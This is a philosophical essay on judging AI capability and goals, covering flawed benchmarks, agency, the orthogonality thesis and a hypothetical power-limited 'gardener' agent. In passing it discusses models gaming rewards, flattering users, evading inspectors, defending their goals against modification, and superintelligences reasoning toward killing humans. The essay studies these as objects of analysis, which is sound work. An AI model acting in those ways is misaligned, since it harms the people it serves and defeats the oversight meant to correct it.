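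Many researchers define capability without mentioning whether the model is trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves models' reasoning, defines whether a problem is within a model's capability by how often the model solves it. If the model gets no correct answers in 128 attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 3/128, or 2.3%. The statistics are sound, but a model that declined to answer 128 times would get the same result as one that tried and failed 128 times. It is usually safe to assume that a model is trying to solve mathematics problems, because its training rewarded correct answers, but much less safe to assume this for tasks it was trained to refuse.

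### When the yardstick is defective

A bad test can give a misleading score even when the system tries to do well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to show how good their models were at software engineering. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the report and changes the code. Automated tests that the model hasn't seen then check the result.

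In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had published in 2024. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems |
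|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things that the problem never mentioned | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but gave the function another name would fail. Another problem described one fault, but its tests covered three.

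A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score may have been due to flaws in the benchmark rather than the models.

The benchmark could also make models look better than they were. OpenAI found that each leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so it had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. With respect to the ability to fix unfamiliar code, this success is a coincidence in Harding and Sharadin's sense.

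The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to stop treating a benchmark's name as the name of a capability. Its method groups test questions that make similar demands, whichever benchmark they come from, and looks for stable patterns of performance in each group. This helps when a single score mixes several abilities, but it would not help with tests that reject correct answers.

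A benchmark has an assigned purpose too, and this one no longer served it. For the audit, OpenAI needed only to compare the test results with what it had built the benchmark to measure, without taking a view about what the models wanted.

### Where a system's goal might be

To use the own-goal standard, we need to know what a system's goal is, if it has one. Suppose a designer trains a gardener on practice farms by rewarding it for each tended plot. No practice farm has more than 10 units, so a gardener with a limit of 10 and a gardener with no limit would behave identically and earn the same reward. The user then sends the gardener to a farm with 1,000 units and tells it to tend as many plots as it can, but it stops at 10.

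The gardener could have tended many more plots, so it has failed if its goal is whatever its training rewarded. But training influences what a system pursues without always producing the goal people intended. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that an agent trained by reward may not adopt the reward function as its own goal. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left descendants, but a person who is happy to have no children is not failing at something she wants.

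The gardener has also failed if its goal is whatever the user tells it to do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, observe that the people who operate AI systems still set most of the systems' goals. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and an engineer gives a coding agent its task. For the most part, the system chooses only its plans and intermediate goals.

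An instruction can give a system a goal, as an employer's request can give an employee one, but only if the system organises its behaviour around the instruction. A self-driving car told to go to a destination might do this by, for instance, finding another route when a road closes. Even then, reaching the destination might be the car's instrumental goal, and doing what passengers ask might be its final goal. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about a trained animal. In a narrow sense its goal is always to get treats, but in a broader sense its trainer can give it a new goal by choosing which trick to reward.

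It is also hard to say which system the instruction belongs to. Harding and Sharadin say a language model is a mathematical function that takes in pieces of text and scores possible next pieces. On their view, an instruction is part of the conditions in which the model operates. But they also suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed across all their tests can count as part of the model. If a company gives a chatbot the same hidden instructions in every conversation, the chatbot may have a goal that the underlying model lacks.

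We might instead look for the goal in the gardener's behaviour. Ward adopts Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system when this is a useful way to describe it. If the gardener always stops at 10, even when someone offers it free units, then a goal with a limit describes it best, and by that goal it has succeeded.

The same behaviour can fit more than one goal. For example, a model might answer every addition question with a number that is one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34. It passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying to add, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. It therefore seems to be trying to add and failing, but it would behave the same way if it were trying to add the numbers and then add one, in which case it has never made a mistake. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour does not fully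 determine what a model's outputs are directed at, and think researchers may need to look inside the model.

The most promising place to look for a goal is an internal state that guides action. Researchers might find a part of the gardener that tracks how many units it holds. If they altered that part to make the count read five too low, and the gardener then stopped at 15, they would have good evidence that it has a limit and isn't just bad at collecting. Philosophers who identify goals with dispositions to behave could accept this evidence, since altering the count reveals a disposition that ordinary observation would miss. Training and instructions would still help explain how the gardener came to have the goal.

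"Own" can mean something stronger than this. Chai and Railton note that humans and other animals form and change their final goals, and that agency itself does not require somebody else to set them. Ward describes a capacity to reflect on one's own values and change oneself, which many philosophers consider essential to being a person. Ward knew of no attempt to test AI systems for this capacity. The own-goal standard would still apply to a system that lacked it, even though the system would have goals that it never chose and could not revise.

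### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is without first identifying its goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of producing a policy, a rule that specifies what to do in each situation. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose rewards at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best at earning them. The paper defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by the second method divided by the probability of getting it by the first.

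If both methods are equally likely to begin with, this ratio is p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a given policy came from optimising a reward. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, can estimate p. A policy with p = 0.8 has a goal-directedness of 4, and one with p = 0.5 has a score of 1. In a variant of the measure, only a few situations carry reward, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

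Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 toy environments, each with 10 states and 4 possible actions. For half of them, they computed the best policy for random rewards, and for the other half they used random policies. They then trained classifiers to tell the best policies from the random ones. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in its current state. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and could reach more states.

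Those are also signs of what earlier researchers called power-seeking, and Xu and Rivera take this overlap as support for their measure. But the overlap is a problem when the measure is applied to agents like the limited gardener, which stops once it has 10 units. Moving on earns more than stopping under most random rewards, so a gardener that stops would tend to look undirected even if it pursued its goal perfectly. A low rating could therefore mean that an agent has no goal or that it has an unusual one.

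Xu and Rivera also experimented with LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of one). Other copies got feedback on only one random token in each answer, to imitate a rare reward. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. When they tested it on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, it still correctly ranked the models by whether they had received feedback on one token, ten tokens or every token, and it identified those trained on every token with an accuracy above 70%.

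This shows that the style of training has a detectable effect on a model's internals. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has goals. In the toy environments, a policy that earns nearly all the available reward behaves as if it wanted that reward. But nobody has shown that a language model trained with feedback on one token per answer pursues any goal, or that it pursues goals further into the future than a model trained with feedback on every token.

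### Whether language models are agents

Ward proposes that an AI system is an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly across a wide range of environments to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts well, but only within chess. Language models cope with many more situations, but irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do. Further training by reward and access to tools such as web search both seem to make their behaviour more coherently goal-directed. Ward concludes that the evidence about language models is mixed.

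Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from its mistakes, and doing all of this without outside control. They count even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust as a modest agent. In their 2026 update, they report that most modern AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. By this account, a current coding agent is clearly an agent, and a more developed one than the vacuum cleaner.

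Constitutivist theories differ on what agency requires, so whether an AI system counts as an agent depends on the theory. If acting requires only aiming to take the means to one's ends, a coding agent that runs its program, sees it crash and revises it probably qualifies. It would then fail by a standard that applies to it as an agent if it settled on a goal but never took a step it represented as necessary for that goal.

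Language models readily produce requests for reasons and replies to them, which Ferrero counts as part of agency. It is harder to tell whether they also respond to reasons. A model that reverses its advice because the layout of a question changed trivially is not responding to a reason in that case. But people are still agents even though they are also swayed by irrelevant things, such as the order of the options on a ballot paper.

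On Velleman's theory, an agent must aim to understand what it is doing. Ward describes experiments in which researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models could then report this tendency although nothing in the training material had mentioned it. Other experiments suggest that models can predict their own behaviour using information that was not in their training data. These abilities do not establish that a model has the aim Velleman requires. To test for this aim, researchers might alter a plan that a model has announced and see whether it then acts on the altered plan in order to make sense to itself. Even if it follows the altered plan, a sceptic could say that it is only producing text that fits what came before.

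Korsgaard's theory is the least favourable to language models. In her theory, action requires a unified agent, and Chai and Railton say that chatbots have no unified self, so if both claims are right, chatbots never act.

That would put a chatbot outside the standard, like the sprinkler and the third gardener, rather than make it a bad agent. A critic who claims that a system fails a constitutive standard has to show that the system has the relevant aim and achieves it badly. A system that explains its own behaviour poorly may be aiming at self-understanding and failing, or it may not be aiming at it at all. Similarly, a low score for universal intelligence may come from inability or from indifference.

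Ward, Chai and Railton all treat agency as a matter of degree, so a constitutivist could say that the standard applies to a system in proportion to how much of an agent it is. But Silverstein's objection to Korsgaard would then apply too, since the less a system resembled an agent, the less its failures would count against it. It seems better to ask about each aim separately. A coding agent might well aim to take the means to its ends without aiming to understand itself, and a critic could then hold it to the standard set by the first aim but not the second.

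### Defective tools

People can judge a system by its assigned purpose without settling whether it has goals of its own. A pocket calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2 is broken. Russell and Norvig remark that we could describe a calculator as an agent that chooses what to display, but that this would hardly help us understand it. Describing it that way doesn't help us see that it is broken, either.

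The same is true of more complicated systems. Chai and Railton mention a release of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew. A change apparently intended to make its answers more agreeable had made them flattering and less useful. Users could reasonably complain about it whether or not it had a goal of pleasing them, and even if it pursued that goal flawlessly.

Legal rules can apply to things that lack the unity Korsgaard requires. Chai and Railton compare AI agents to companies, which courts can fine or break up even though a company has no single mind. They suggest the law could hold AI agents to account in much the same way. Such rules would be external standards, and courts could apply them even while philosophers disagree about what action is.

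Judging an AI system by its assigned purpose is difficult when several people assign it different purposes. In Russell and Norvig's example of an automated taxi, a good trip is safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, and they note that these aims conflict. The passenger may care most about speed and the owner about profit, while people crossing the road want the taxi to slow down. A cautious taxi could therefore serve the passenger's purpose badly and everyone else's very well.

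A designer's purpose can also be bad. Chai and Railton argue that the world would be no safer if capable AI systems did exactly what malicious designers and users wanted. If the gardeners' designer had wanted the neighbours' units seized, the unlimited gardener would have worked exactly as intended and the limited gardener would have been faulty, although neither would have reasoned differently.

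## Whether greater intelligence includes the judgement of ends

If the two gardeners differ only in their goals, making either one more intelligent should make it better at gardening without changing its goal. Many people expect otherwise. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as they become more intelligent. If so, the unlimited gardener would stop seizing its neighbours' units once it was intelligent enough. Whether the assumption is right depends partly on what we mean by "intelligence".

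### Why Bostrom avoids the word "rationality"

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning because he wants to know what different systems would do. A system with this skill could be very powerful even if it failed every test of prudence or morality. "Rationality" would suit his purpose less well, since some philosophers call people irrational because of what they want, as Parfit did with his example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, and needs only the weaker claim that he is not necessarily unintelligent.

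One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, such as that paperclips are not worth making, and that these beliefs would change what it wants. The Humean theory of motivation blocks the objection, because on that theory beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Since the theory is disputed, Bostrom gives three ways in which orthogonality could hold without it:

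1. Some beliefs can motivate on their own, but an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them.
2. An agent could become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs of this kind.
3. Somebody could build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, but which still pursues its goal intelligently.

Bostrom similarly argues that even if there were moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, an agent might lack some faculty that this understanding requires and still be perfect at choosing means. This claim about which agents are possible is hard to refute, but it is much less informative about whether the agents people actually build will lack that faculty.

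### Definitions that require reasonable ends

Some philosophers define intelligence or rationality so that an agent with absurd ends does not qualify. Arbital replies that refusing to call an agent intelligent because it only wants paperclips does not change what it can do. The agent might still be able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy.

That is a good reply if we want to predict what the agent will do, but people also use "intelligent" to evaluate. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They conclude that every definition of it involves choices about what is valuable. For example, OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance at economically valuable work, which leaves out other kinds of work.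 If they are right, Bostrom's definition involves such a choice too. But this doesn't help someone who wants to build good ends into the definition, because no definition determines what an agent with great skill and bad ends would do.

Some definitions of AGI mention the agent's goals. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) includes one from Roli and colleagues, under which a truly general AI must identify and refine its goals without human help. An agent that makes paperclips could satisfy this definition by refining its idea of a paperclip, without judging whether paperclips are worth making.

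*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) objects to separating intelligence from goals at all. It describes an alternative in which a system's purpose is whatever the system does. Taken literally, this means a system can never fail at its purpose, which is also true of a gardener whose goal is inferred entirely from its behaviour.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps intelligence separate from the judgement of ends, and calls whatever governs the choice of what to optimise "wisdom". Its evidence that wisdom doesn't come with intelligence is that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter users and make things up. This evidence is mixed, because making things up may be a failure of ability rather than a sign of bad ends.

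### Paperclips and questions of fact

Arbital also has an argument that does not depend on definitions. An agent that wants paperclips has to work out how many a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. Answering these questions of fact does not require deciding what is good or right, so an agent that never considers what is good could answer them as well as anyone.

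On this account, the paperclip maker never considers the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with us about it. Watching the agent might teach us a lot about how to make paperclips, but not whether they are worth making. We can therefore accept orthogonality without being moral relativists.

A critic could object that the same style of argument would show that there are brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital's answer is that a false belief about arithmetic would get in the way of designing machines or doing physics, but a preference for paperclips wouldn't, because science is as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases.

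No real agent can investigate everything, so it has to decide which facts are worth finding out. *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that an agent's final goal could be arbitrary but argues that the agent would need some system of values to reason its way towards that goal. This may be true, but the values could all be instrumental. An AI that makes paperclips can rank experiments by how much they are likely to help it make more. To challenge the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that such rankings tend to turn into moral values.

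The same Arbital page includes a more technical worry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He suggests that systems whose only goal is to expand their own influence may have an advantage, because a system with any other goal might have to work constantly to stop its internal processes from promoting their own spread instead. He did not expect this disadvantage to be catastrophic. In a simple model where chance affects the productivity of two rival projects, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive.

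If Christiano is right, the strong orthogonality thesis is not strictly true, because pursuing some goals would involve difficulty beyond that of the task itself. That would help us predict which systems will win a competition, but it would not show that the losers are irrational, just as an honest trader is not irrational for earning less than a dishonest one.

### A charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis if "intelligence" means what Bostrom means by it. They object to its use in a well-known argument:

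1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it might lead to our extinction.

They think the two premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to any given goal. If so, the argument is invalid, because it changes the meaning of a word halfway through.

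Using instrumental intelligence in both premises does not seem to work. A chess program can be far better than any human at choosing moves and still be harmless, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. It would become dangerous only if it realised, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. That would require stepping back from the game and considering what else is relevant, which Müller and Cannon regard as a feature of general intelligence. An adult does the same when she lets a child win because she has decided that the game should be fun for both of them.

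They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They see no principled reason why a program that can think this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

If both premises instead refer to general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Humans have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent agent could not do the same.

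This puts the burden of proof on people who use the argument. But an agent's ability to revise its goals does not show that it will revise them, let alone improve them. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Judging goals by the goals one has

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goals. But it needs a criterion to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, that criterion is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal.

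The limited gardener would reason the same way about removing its limit. Without the limit, it would go on to hold more than 10 units, which it wants never to do.

There are exceptions, because an agent's current goal can favour adopting a different one. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts because this will leave more paperclips. Bostrom mentions that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

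Häggström responds to the example of the Go program by distinguishing being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider anything that we can, but its intelligence would also stop it from believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and the program would reject the claim because it is intelligent.

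But this isn't what people mean by "better", and the program might well discover that keeping promises is better in our sense. Häggström's stronger answer is that the program might not act on that discovery. It could correctly work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still do it, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the Commandments.

Häggström's main argument assumes that the agent has a definite final goal that it applies to every choice, including the choice of goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. He answered that an agent that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

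Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of this kind. Like the reply that people who play chess to lose are playing a variant of chess, his answer protects the general claim but doesn't help us tell whether a particular machine is a paperclip maximiser.

People do not always reflect in the way Häggström describes. On Williams's account, someone who vividly imagines a different life may come to want it without first checking whether the change would serve her existing desires. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are intelligent. Even if he is right, a trained machine might be similarly confused.

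His argument is therefore a prediction about agents with clear and stable goals, and for them it is convincing. It does not settle whether they are right to keep those goals. Someone who believes in external reasons can agree that the paperclip maximiser will keep making paperclips and still think it has excellent reasons to stop.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. He also points out that humans might not be safe even if all three claims were true. If morality required maximising pleasure, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with something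 that feels more pleasure.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But if being a genuine moral agent partly means being moved by moral truths, we would have to know whether a given AI is one before we could expect this of it.

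Discovering moral truths may be easier than being motivated by them. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Such an AI could be an excellent adviser, but its answers would not necessarily affect its goals.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024) argues that many critics of orthogonality overlook this difference. The thesis allows that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning. It might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still want only paperclips. In a summary of the paper, Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the team's opponents, which would be bad for the team, so his present goal gives him no reason to change it.

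A moral realist can try to close the gap with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. This differs from Williams's internalism about reasons. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards moral internalism. Realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so we can't assume that many people hold both views.

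Dung argues that even the strongest form of moral internalism does not support the prediction. Internalists have long had to explain amoralists, who talk skilfully about morality but feel no motivation to act on it. Their usual answer is that amoralists do not make genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Internalists can give the same answer about a machine that states that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. Internalism therefore allows that such a machine could exist, as long as its statement is not a sincere moral judgement.

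I think that this defeats the attempt to derive good behaviour from a theory about moral language.

A realist can still hold that the machine is ignoring decisive reasons, but this is a judgement of the machine and does not predict how it will behave.

### Whether thinking depends on particular values

According to Dung, to refute orthogonality, a critic has to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has particular goals. Peter Railton came close to this in 2020. Citing evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, he suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove the ethical capacity from an intelligent system without damaging its capacity to respond to evidence.

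Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. That is a fair answer if Railton means only that intelligent systems will recognise what is ethically relevant. But if "responding" includes being moved to act, Railton is making the kind of claim Dung asks for, and only evidence about how systems learn can settle it.

Dung finds some evidence on the other side in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Engineers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including silly ones. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing properly. This shows that skill can serve many different targets, although a system doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as its goal. Dung leaves open whether engineers could produce much broader abilities with such a wide range of rewards.

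In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that no intelligence could work without a rich set of values, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, ways, and everyday life is far less restricted than chess. Organisms cope because evolution has given them tastes and fears that direct their attention to what matters for survival. Heylighen thinks language models cope because they have learned from human writing what is likely to come next, which reflects people's values as well as their knowledge. If a user asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production, a language model would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

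Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent must ignore most possibilities, but it does not need moral values to do so. A chess program can learn which moves tend to win and ignore the rest. He objects that an agent devoted to a single goal would have to work out how every possible step affected that goal. But it could use rules of thumb instead, as ambitious people do.

His point about language models is more persuasive, though it has limits. A model that has learned to continue human writing can continue a villain's speech in character. And even if current models do absorb decent values along with their knowledge, they do so because of how people train them. That gives us some reason to expect decent behaviour from similar systems, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent without those values is impossible or irrational.

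### Practices instead of final goals

All these arguments assume that an intelligent agent has final goals, whether or not it can revise them. In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. In this view, people act rationally by following the standards of practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice in this sense includes ways of acting, standards for judging actions, and resources, which help sustain and develop one another.

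Grietzer's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". A good mathematician wants mathematics to flourish, but she promotes it by doing good mathematics, not by bribing referees. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, and Grietzer treats this as a condition that any such practice must meet. The actions within the practice that are best by its own standards must also be roughly the best at promoting more such actions in future. The match need not be perfect. If a billionaire offered mathematics $100 billion on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, that long division would do the most to promote mathematics, even though it would be very dull mathematics.

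The same structure applies to virtues such as kindness. Grietzer proposes that an agent should add two scores, one for how kind an action is and one for how much kindness the agent can expect of itself later. Both scores have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower, for example 3 where the first is 10.

| Action | Kindness now | Expected later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very kind, with little later effect | 10 | 1 | 11 |
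| Slightly less kind, with a large later effect | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Cruel, with the largest possible later effect | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent will accept a small loss of kindness now for more later, but no amount of later kindness can justify cruelty. An agent that only maximised the total kindness in its future might choose a cruel action.

The table also shows that a utility function can describe such an agent, as Grietzer acknowledges. The function is unusual because it gives heavy weight to the action itself as well as its results. So an observer can still apply something like the own-goal standard by asking how well the agent does what it is committed to doing. Likewise, the limited gardener's refusal ever to hold more than 10 units concerns how it gardens as well as how many plots it tends.

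The standards of mathematics don't come from any one mathematician's wishes. A mathematician can be wrong about what good mathematics is, and the standards change as the field develops. They are external to somebody with no interest in mathematics, but a committed mathematician accepts them by taking part, much as a chess player accepts checkmate as the goal of the game. Unlike the constitutive standards that Velleman and Korsgaard propose, which would apply to her as an agent, these apply to her only as a mathematician, so she can escape them by giving up mathematics.

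Grietzer's account also offers an alternative to Häggström's picture of reflection. A mathematician can revise her idea of good mathematics by noticing which kinds of work support and enrich one another, without testing each change against a fixed final goal. If AI systems could reflect like this, their values might develop in ways that Häggström's argument doesn't predict, though not necessarily ways we would like.

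It is less clear what a practice rules out. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it searches for papers, or when it takes over the Earth's resources to get more computing power. Mathematics may have natural boundaries that exclude the second, but Grietzer does not treat this as settled, and relies on virtues such as kindness and honesty to keep practices from harming outsiders. The unlimited gardener could be devoted to gardening as a practice and still need a further standard that rules out interfering with its neighbours' units.

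Grietzer also predicts that agents of this kind will be more stable in training than agents that maximise an outcome. When a kind action succeeds in promoting kindness, the success reinforces acting kindly. By contrast, if a government sets up a secret police to protect democracy, the police may gradually take over. Experiments could test this prediction, and if it is right, engineers have a good reason to build such agents. But Grietzer accepts that agents that maximise outcomes may also be a natural kind of agent, so the prediction does not refute Bostrom's thesis. To prove those agents irrational, Grietzer would need to show that the way people reason within practices is a standard for every agent, including one that takes part in no practice.

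## Agents whose goals forbid gaining power

The limited gardener can pursue its goal faultlessly and still seem foolish for having a goal that ties its hands. Critics can turn this worry into an argument against the strong orthogonality thesis:

1. Power helps an agent achieve almost any final goal.
2. So an agent that refuses power achieves less than an equally intelligent agent that accepts it.
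3. An agent that achieves less than its intelligence would allow is handicapped.
4. So a goal that forbids gaining power handicaps any agent that has it, and the strong thesis is false for such goals.

Bostrom defends something like the first claim, but only for a wide range of goals. The second claim drops that qualification and doesn't specify what the agent achieves less of. The limited gardener tends fewer plots than it could, but it also wants never to hold more than 10 units, so acquiring an eleventh would make it fail at its goal for good. Keeping to the limit is therefore part of achieving that goal.

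The limited gardener still has ordinary reasons to want some kinds of power. It wants to acquire units until it has 10, stay in working order, and learn about soil. If it stopped at 7 units out of excessive caution, it would tend 14 plots and score only 70% by its own goal.

### The bungling gardener

A low plot count can also come from incompetence. Suppose a gardener wants to tend as many plots as possible and takes all 1,000 units, but floods some plots, forgets others, and ends up tending only 20.

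| | Limited gardener | Unlimited gardener | Bungling gardener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots tended | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Units held | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plots per unit | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Own goal | 20 of 20 (100%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |

Of the three gardeners, only the bungling one has failed by the own-goal standard. An observer who counts only plots can't tell it from the limited gardener, and one who counts only units will rank it equal to the unlimited gardener, even though 10 units would have been enough for everything it did.

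Counting plots tended per unit also identifies the bungling gardener, and it doesn't require knowing what anyone wants. But a gardener that picked up one unit, tended two plots and then stopped would get the maximum score of 2, whether it wanted to tend 20 plots or 2,000.

Training would help confirm the diagnosis. The bungling gardener would tend more plots once it learned not to flood them, but the limited gardener already tends as many as 10 units allow. The bungling gardener can fairly be called "handicapped" because its clumsiness keeps it from getting what it wants.

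### Paying for restraint

Arbital's test also counts against the handicap objection. The test compares an agent that wants something for its own sake with one paid to pursue it. A hired gardener that had to keep the limit to be paid would do no better than the limited gardener. The objection compares the limited gardener with one hired for a different job, tending as many plots as possible.

Paying someone to refuse power is more awkward than paying someone to make paperclips. Arbital imagines paying in wealth, but wealth is a form of power. If the payment came in units, the hired gardener would break the limit by collecting it, so the employer would have to offer something else, such as a gift to somebody the hired gardener cares about. The employer would also need inspectors, because the hired gardener might hide an eleventh unit if it thought nobody would notice. The limited gardener has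 no such temptation, so it may keep the limit better than a hired gardener would.

In the test, a goal's difficulty includes only the difficulty of finding actions that would achieve it. Arbital accepts that if agents with certain goals also had special trouble making sure they kept those goals, this would count against the thesis. Refusing power might cause such trouble. Suppose somebody is coming to remove the gardener's limit, and a lock for the gate costs 50 units. The limited gardener will not buy the lock, whereas the unlimited gardener could use everything it has to defend its goal. It is unclear how much this counts against the thesis, since a hired gardener that had to keep the same limit couldn't buy the lock either.

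### Goals that are too easy

The own-goal standard also has weaknesses. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes always scores 100%, because no outcome is better for it than any other. Christian Tarsney sets such cases aside in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that a system like this effectively has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent.

But a trivial goal is not necessarily empty, because an agent that has one can still prefer some outcomes to others. For example, a gardener that wanted only to never hold more than 10 units would succeed perfectly by doing nothing. Refusing power is easy for an agent that wants nothing else, and the limited gardener has a more demanding goal only because it also wants plots.

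An agent could also raise its score by adopting an easier goal. If the bungling gardener decided after a bad season that it wanted to tend only 20 plots, its score would rise from 1% to 100% even though it had tended no more plots. A judge can prevent this by scoring the agent against the goal it had when it acted.

A perfect score on a trivial goal is still no evidence of ability, so judging an agent's ability also requires knowing how hard its goal was. The handicap objection still fails, because a gardener sitting in a shed need not be defective.

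### When a goal limits intelligence

Some goals make it hard for an agent to be intelligent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong accepts that the orthogonality thesis is false if read literally, and he excludes goals that refer directly or indirectly to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent might want to be much less efficient, or want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. It is hard to see how such an agent could have become brilliant. Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent 20 years to check. He defends the thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

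A ban on gaining power might refer to the agent's intelligence, because learning can be a form of power. Tarsney understands power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still ignore the information and do whatever it would have done otherwise. It may also gain new options, such as watering plants only if the forecast is dry. Learning of this kind therefore never reduces an agent's power in Tarsney's sense, and often increases it.

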